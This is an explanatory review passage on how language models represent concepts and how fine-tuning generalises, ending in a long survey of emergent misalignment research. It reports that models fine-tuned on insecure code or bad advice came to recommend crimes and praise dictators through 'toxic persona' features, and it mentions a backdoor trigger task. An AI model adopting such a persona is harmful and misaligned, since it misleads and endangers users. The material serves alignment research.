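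Larger models did not match the English categories better than smaller ones. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, which was as high as or higher than models a hundred times its size. When the researchers translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, larger models did better. Shani and colleagues suggest that the smaller models had seen too little text in those languages. If so, size helps mainly when data are scarce, which does not fit the idea that greater capacity alone makes representations more alike.

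Models agreed much less with people about typicality, meaning how good an example of its category an item is. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector was to that of its category name and compared this closeness with human typicality ratings. For most models, the correlation was below 0.2. Word2Vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 0.35 to 0.44 on the three datasets. The layers that separated the categories best generally matched the typicality ratings even less well than the models' initial word vectors did.

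A model may have information about typicality even if the correlation here is low, because the distance between two vectors combines every property that affects them, such as how common or formal a word is. A probe might find a direction that orders birds by typicality even though "penguin" is as close to "bird" as "robin" is.

Shani and colleagues also tracked the categories across 57 saved copies of OLMo-7B, from training step 1,000 to step 557,000. Agreement with the human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 steps and then improved slowly. Over the later period, the layer with the best agreement moved from about layer 29 to layer 23, closer to the middle of the network. Shani and colleagues interpret this move as a reorganisation towards more efficient representations. The change of layer only shows where the categories were easiest to recover, although other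 measures, such as the number of dimensions the activity occupied, also changed quickly at first and then slowly.

### Do models compress concepts more efficiently than people?

The paper's boldest claim is that models compress concepts more efficiently than people, who keep richer but less compact ones. It rests on a score in which lower is better:

L = I(X;C) + β × average squared distance from an item to the centre of its cluster

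I(X;C) is how many bits of information an item's cluster C gives about the item's identity X, so it is smaller when there are fewer, larger clusters. The second term measures how spread out the clusters are. With β set to 1, the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories for every number of clusters tested.

K-means chooses its clusters to make the second term as small as possible. It does so in the model's own space, and the score then judges the human categories by distances in a model's space too. Suppose a model places four animals along a line, with the robin at 0, the bat at 1, the penguin at 5 and the seal at 6, roughly from air to sea. K-means puts the robin with the bat and the penguin with the seal. People instead group the two birds and the two mammals. Suppose their own sense of similarity puts the robin at 0, the penguin at 1, the bat at 5 and the seal at 6:

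| Grouping | I(X;C) | Spread in the model's space | Spread in people's space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and bat, penguin and seal | 1 bit | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| Robin and penguin, bat and seal | 1 bit | 6.25 | 0.25 |

In the model's space, the model's grouping scores 1.25 and people's grouping scores 7.25, where a lower score means a more compact grouping. In people's space, the two scores are swapped. Neither grouping is more efficient in itself, because each is more compact in the space it came from.

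The method favours the models so strongly that their lower scores are weak evidence about human concepts. It doesn't guarantee those lower scores, because k-means can miss the best clusters and ignores the score's first term, which is lower when clusters differ in size. A fairer test would score one model's clusters in another model's space alongside the human categories, or measure distances using people's own judgements of similarity. The score also adds bits to squared distances. Unless the vectors are rescaled first, doubling their length quadruples the second term without changing any relation between concepts.

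Shani and colleagues suggest that people's apparent inefficiency supports flexible reasoning, but they did not test this. They did check whether models with better L scores also do better on MMLU. Across 13 instruction-tuned models, the correlation was −0.20 (p = 0.51), though the main text prints the p-value as if it were a second correlation. With so few models, only a correlation stronger than about 0.55 would have been statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

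This is consistent with Conklin and colleagues' finding that models with more information about the next token per bit about the current one tended to do better on benchmarks. Their measure bases relevance on an external standard, the text the model must predict, whereas L counts a cluster as meaningful if its members lie close together in the model's own space. A model could therefore score well on one measure and badly on the other.

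### One story in three languages

Brain imaging allows a comparison that does not depend on people's explicit judgements. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) used brain recordings of 49 English, 35 Chinese and 29 French speakers listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, throughout the brain.

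The researchers first compared three versions of the language model BERT, each trained on only one of the languages. They fitted a rotation between two models on half of the story's roughly 1,650 sentences and tested it on the other half. Compared with untrained models, the average correlation between matching sentences was 0.05 in the first layer, rose to 0.15 in the later middle layers and fell to 0.12 in the last. These values are low, but the models had no training text in common and the rotation could not stretch or bend either model's representation space.

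Zada and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts an English listener's brain activity from the English model's representation of each sentence. They tested it on a part of the story they had not used for fitting, comparing its predictions with the brain activity of French and Chinese listeners who heard the same sentences in their own languages. They repeated the test with formulas fitted to French and to Chinese listeners. The formulas worked across languages in most of the brain regions where they worked within one language. Their predictions were slightly weaker across languages, and the difference was significant in areas that process the sounds of speech.

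This suggests that speakers of different languages represent some of a story's content in similar ways, and that a language model's representations contain information about that content. But translated sentences also tend to match in length and emotional tone, which could account for some of the success. The study used one story, and its evidence is correlational. Patching experiments test causal reuse in models, but nobody has done the equivalent in people, which would mean inserting a French listener's brain state into an English listener.

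## Can fine-tuning on scattered examples create or shift a shared representation?

Comparing finished models can only reveal existing structure. Researchers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on new examples, and test how much its behavior changes beyond those examples. If many separate examples have a common cause, the model could learn each one separately or represent the cause once. If it represents the cause, its answers should also change on questions unlike any of the examples. Similarly, some code models learned a function in Python and could then write it in other languages.

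### Naming a city from its distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on separate statements about code-named places, such as that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but none of the statements revealed this. Locating the city takes about three statements, because one distance narrows it to a circle around Sydney and a distance from a second place usually leaves two possible points.

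The experiment used five hidden cities, with about 5,000 statements for each. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so a model could not guess from a close neighbour. The researchers also added noise to the distances to prevent exact matches with figures memorised in earlier training. When asked to name a hidden city, the models were right 56 per cent of the time. They also gave the right local food a probability of 57 per cent when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. The models had therefore connected the code name to information about the place from earlier training.

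A model trained this way might say "Paris" for any code name, so Treutlein and colleagues also counted how often it gave the same answer for the other code names. The models named the correct city more often for its own code name than for the others. The researchers also put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model without this fine-tuning, and it failed to identify the cities. They concluded that the fine-tuned models had probably inferred the cities during training rather than recalling the statements when asked. The comparison is uneven because fine-tuning used about 25 times as many statements per city, but going from 10 to 200 statements in the prompt had hardly helped.

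The ability was unreliable on other tasks. Models trained on single inputs and outputs of a function could usually define simple functions such as x + 14, but struggled with ones that combined multiplication and addition. They scored only 6 percentage points above the baseline when composing two learned functions. They also did poorly, though better than chance, when the examples were drawn at random from two unnamed functions, so that there was no code name to attach the knowledge to. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

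### One added direction

Treutlein and colleagues could not look inside OpenAI's models. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated several of the tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open model. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a layer's weights W and trains a small correction made of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

For an input x, the correction adds the vector BAx to the layer's output, so the added vector can vary with the input. When the researchers fine-tuned a single layer, however, almost all the added vectors lay along the same line, both on training examples and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Fine-tuning had in effect added one fixed direction to the model's activity.

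Wang, Engels and colleagues then trained a single vector and left the rest of the model unchanged. This generalised at least as well as LoRA on every task except one. In one of the tasks, the answer in the training examples was consistently the safer of two options but was never described as safe. The direction extracted from that fine-tune promoted words such as "cautious" in English and words for reducing things in Chinese and Kannada. The researchers suggest that the model already represented caution and that its later layers already used this representation for many purposes, so pushing along one direction was enough to change them all.

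The learned directions are harder to interpret for functions. They were quite different from the obvious candidate, the difference between the model's activity at a phrase such as "divide by four" and its activity at the code name. They were also quite different from each other when training restarted with a different random seed. Several directions can therefore have the same effect on later layers, so no single direction is the representation of the function.

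The finding also depends on restricting the fine-tuning. When the researchers trained all layers at once, Gemma hardly generalised on the city and function tasks, probably because it overfitted. The exception among the tasks was a "backdoor" task, in which the models learned to behave differently after a trigger but could not report that there was one.

### From insecure code to harmful advice

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a more worrying case, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the resulting model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on 48 that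 Betley and colleagues had chosen in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the eight questions were picked afterwards for their interesting results. The 6 per cent figure is therefore the better guide to how common the behaviour was.

The most informative control used the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The model had therefore generalized something about an assistant that would give such code to an unsuspecting user, rather than knowledge of the code itself.

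In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on any dataset of incorrect answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and fine-tuning on correct answers never did. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

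They also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for incorrect answers. It too became misaligned in several fields. A reward is a single number with much less information than a written answer, so the researchers suggest that training may have used a representation the model already had.

### Persona features

To look for that representation, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's pretraining text. They compared each feature's average activity before and after fine-tuning on incorrect answers, then steered the original model with the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Strengthening these made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening them made the misaligned models behave better.

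The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", responds mostly to the speech of morally questionable characters. Its increase during fine-tuning perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

These features suggest how fine-tuning on one narrow topic could change a model's behavior on others. The kind of character speaking is a latent variable in ordinary text, and representing it helps a model predict what comes next. If fine-tuning on incorrect car advice strengthens the feature for a bad character, the model becomes more likely to produce that advice, which lowers the training error. But the same feature also influences what the model says about other subjects, including money and power.

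A single bad character doesn't fully describe these models, however, because different datasets activated different mixtures of features. The model trained on insecure code had the most distinctive mixture. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. OpenAI's later paper *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* identified the feature whose activity fell most in misaligned models. This feature responds to instructive, explanatory text, similar to ChatGPT's usual tone. Strengthening it cut misalignment to below 1 per cent in every misaligned model.

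Fine-tuning may therefore weaken the usual assistant as well as strengthen a bad character. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar alternative account, in which narrow training erodes the good behaviour that a model learned earlier. That would explain why harmless data can also cause a little misalignment. But the eroded behaviour cannot just be refusing harmful requests, since a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse them became about as misaligned as the ordinary one.

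The broad misalignment was easy to reverse. After 35 small training steps on correct health advice, the misalignment score of the insecure-code model fell to 0.5 per cent. The retrained model was still more likely to write insecure code than one that OpenAI had re-aligned with secure code, so a model can keep writing insecure code after its broader misalignment has been reversed.

### Do different datasets produce the same direction?

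Turner and colleagues (2025) made emergent misalignment easier to study by fine-tuning smaller open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. One 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while almost always remaining coherent. Soligo and colleagues (2025) then looked for a common direction in such models by subtracting each model's average activity on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. The directions from different datasets mostly had a cosine similarity above 0.8. Soligo and colleagues concluded that different fine-tunes converge on one representation of misalignment.

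Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this holds only for datasets in a similar format. They added insecure code and a dataset of odd aesthetic preferences, and rewrote some conversations as programming tasks that kept the same content:

| Model | Fine-tuning datasets compared | Cosine similarity of directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
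| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

Removing the medical model's own direction from its activity cut its misalignment from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent. Removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.3 per cent. The same content caused 52.5 per cent less misalignment on average when written as code than when written as advice.

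This rules out a single direction that works for every fine-tune, at least in Olmo, but not a common component. A difference between averages includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of answers, possibly including a tendency to reply in code. The toxic persona feature did become more active in GPT-4o after training on either insecure code or bad advice.

Li and colleagues also object to the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from the average training question in the original model's activity. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to closer questions. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This somewhat overstates the relationship, because it comes from averages over groups of questions and from the best layer for each model.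 For the advice datasets, but not for insecure code, closer questions were also more open-ended and so easier to answer badly.

When the researchers instead told the original models to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08, but models differed widely. The correlation was −0.66 in Olmo, almost the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 in Gemma. The distance effect shows that misalignment is stronger near the training data, but a persona that a model adopts more readily in familiar contexts would produce the same pattern.

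### Why is the narrow solution harder to learn?

A model could also fit the training data by giving bad medical advice and changing nothing else. In 2026 Soligo and colleagues asked why this does not happen by default. To get a narrow model for comparison, they had to add a penalty to the training objective:

total error = error on the bad medical advice + λ × change in answers on other subjects

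With a large enough penalty weight λ, the model learned to give bad medical advice while behaving normally elsewhere. Ordinary training does not find this narrow solution. The narrow and general solutions produce the same bad medical advice, so the medical data do not favor either one, but the penalty makes training favor the narrow one.

Soligo and colleagues argue that without the penalty, training favours the general solution because it is more efficient and more stable. It is more efficient in that it fits the medical data equally well with a smaller change to the weights, much as the general circuit does in grokking. Suppose a harmful answer's score must rise by 6 to fit the training data. If the model already has a direction for harmful intent that raises the score by 3 per unit, a change of size 2 is enough. A direction that affects only medical questions might raise it by 1.5 per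 unit, so it would need a change of size 4, and a penalty on squared weights would be four times as large. If both changes are the same size, the general one reaches a lower error. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* summarises the result as a consistently lower error for the general solution, even on the narrow task.

The general solution is more stable in the sense that adding random noise to the weights reduces its performance on the medical data less. More of the nearby weight settings therefore work too, so training can reach the solution and stay there more easily.

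The argument explains which solution is more efficient in a given model, but not why the model's earlier training made it so. Other evidence is broadly consistent with the argument. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned on other subjects. A schedule they did not try might still produce one.

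The timing of misalignment is a more serious problem for the idea that the general solution is easier to learn. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of models during fine-tuning on insecure code and compared them with models trained on secure code. On average, the insecure-code models had learned 93 per cent of the task by the last copy that showed no significant misalignment. If the general solution is easier, one might expect the broad change to come before the models have learned most of the task.

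The behaviour may lag behind the internal change, however. In the OpenAI experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the training answers were bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, suggest another explanation. They compared how often models showed a trained behaviour inside its original subject (p) and outside it (q). Across many training settings and several model families, the results lay close to one line:

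Φ⁻¹(q) = a + b Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ is again the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution. If a is −3 and b is 1, a rate of 98 per cent inside the subject corresponds to 17 per cent outside it, and 93 per cent inside corresponds to 6 per cent outside. Near the top of the scale, stopping training slightly early therefore lowers task performance only a little but removes much of the spread, even though the same change produces both the task performance and the spread.

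Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved models along the line relating how much they showed a behaviour in the subject they were trained on to how much they showed it elsewhere. Fine-tuning only the later layers made this line less steep for unsafe behaviour, so models learned the behaviour well in its own subject but showed less of it elsewhere. How far a behaviour spreads therefore depends partly on which layers are fine-tuned.

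### How robust is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original result in GPT-4o with 240 new prompts. But of the 12 open models they tested, only the two largest instruction-tuned ones, with 235 and 671 billion weights, became misaligned in both runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that fine-tuning on insecure code reduced alignment in all four models it tested, two from OpenAI and two very large open models. Turner and colleagues produced misalignment in much smaller models by fine-tuning them on bad advice, so size matters less with other data.

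Some reported details of misalignment come from the data or the scoring. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a few good examples erased misalignment almost at once, then traced most of this effect to differences in answer length. When the lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the rate of misalignment depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and that two models with similar rates can behave very differently.

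### What existed before fine-tuning

The most direct evidence that the relevant structure predates fine-tuning comes from Nadaf, who gave an unmodified Qwen2.5 14B the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activity over its tokens reflected how the instruction had described the speaker. Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference in each of four subject areas. The overlap between subject areas was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random sets of four directions.

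Nadaf then removed these persona directions from the model's activity throughout a misaligning fine-tune. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the unmodified model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. The removal result is hard to interpret because the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. Either that behaviour normally depends on the persona directions, or removing them blocked learning more generally. The experiment also used only one model, in which insecure code caused no more visible misalignment than the same code presented as teaching material, so the original control did not work there.

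Examples in a prompt can also make a model misaligned, as *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) notes, even though they do not change its weights. So the model must already be able to produce the broad behaviour, and the examples only bring it out. This effect depends on how the prompt presents the harmful answers.

The origin of the persona directions is much less clear. Nadaf extracted them from a model already trained as an assistant, so they could have formed during that training or during pretraining. OpenAI found the toxic persona feature with a sparse autoencoder trained on pretraining text, which suggests that the feature formed during pretraining, but nobody has followed such a feature through pretraining to see what produced it.

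Changing the pretraining data is a more direct test. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models from four pretraining conditions, including one with extra examples of aligned AI, all became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets, and no condition gave consistent protection. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used an artificial world in which each task had two versions. Alignment training taught the first version, and narrow fine-tuning then taught the second in one setting. A larger share of the second version in pretraining hardly affected how far this change spread to other settings for an easy task, but for a hard task it raised the spread, relative to the change in the trained setting, from about 0.20 to 0.37. These experiments measured behaviour, so they don't show whether the different pretraining data also produced different internal representations.
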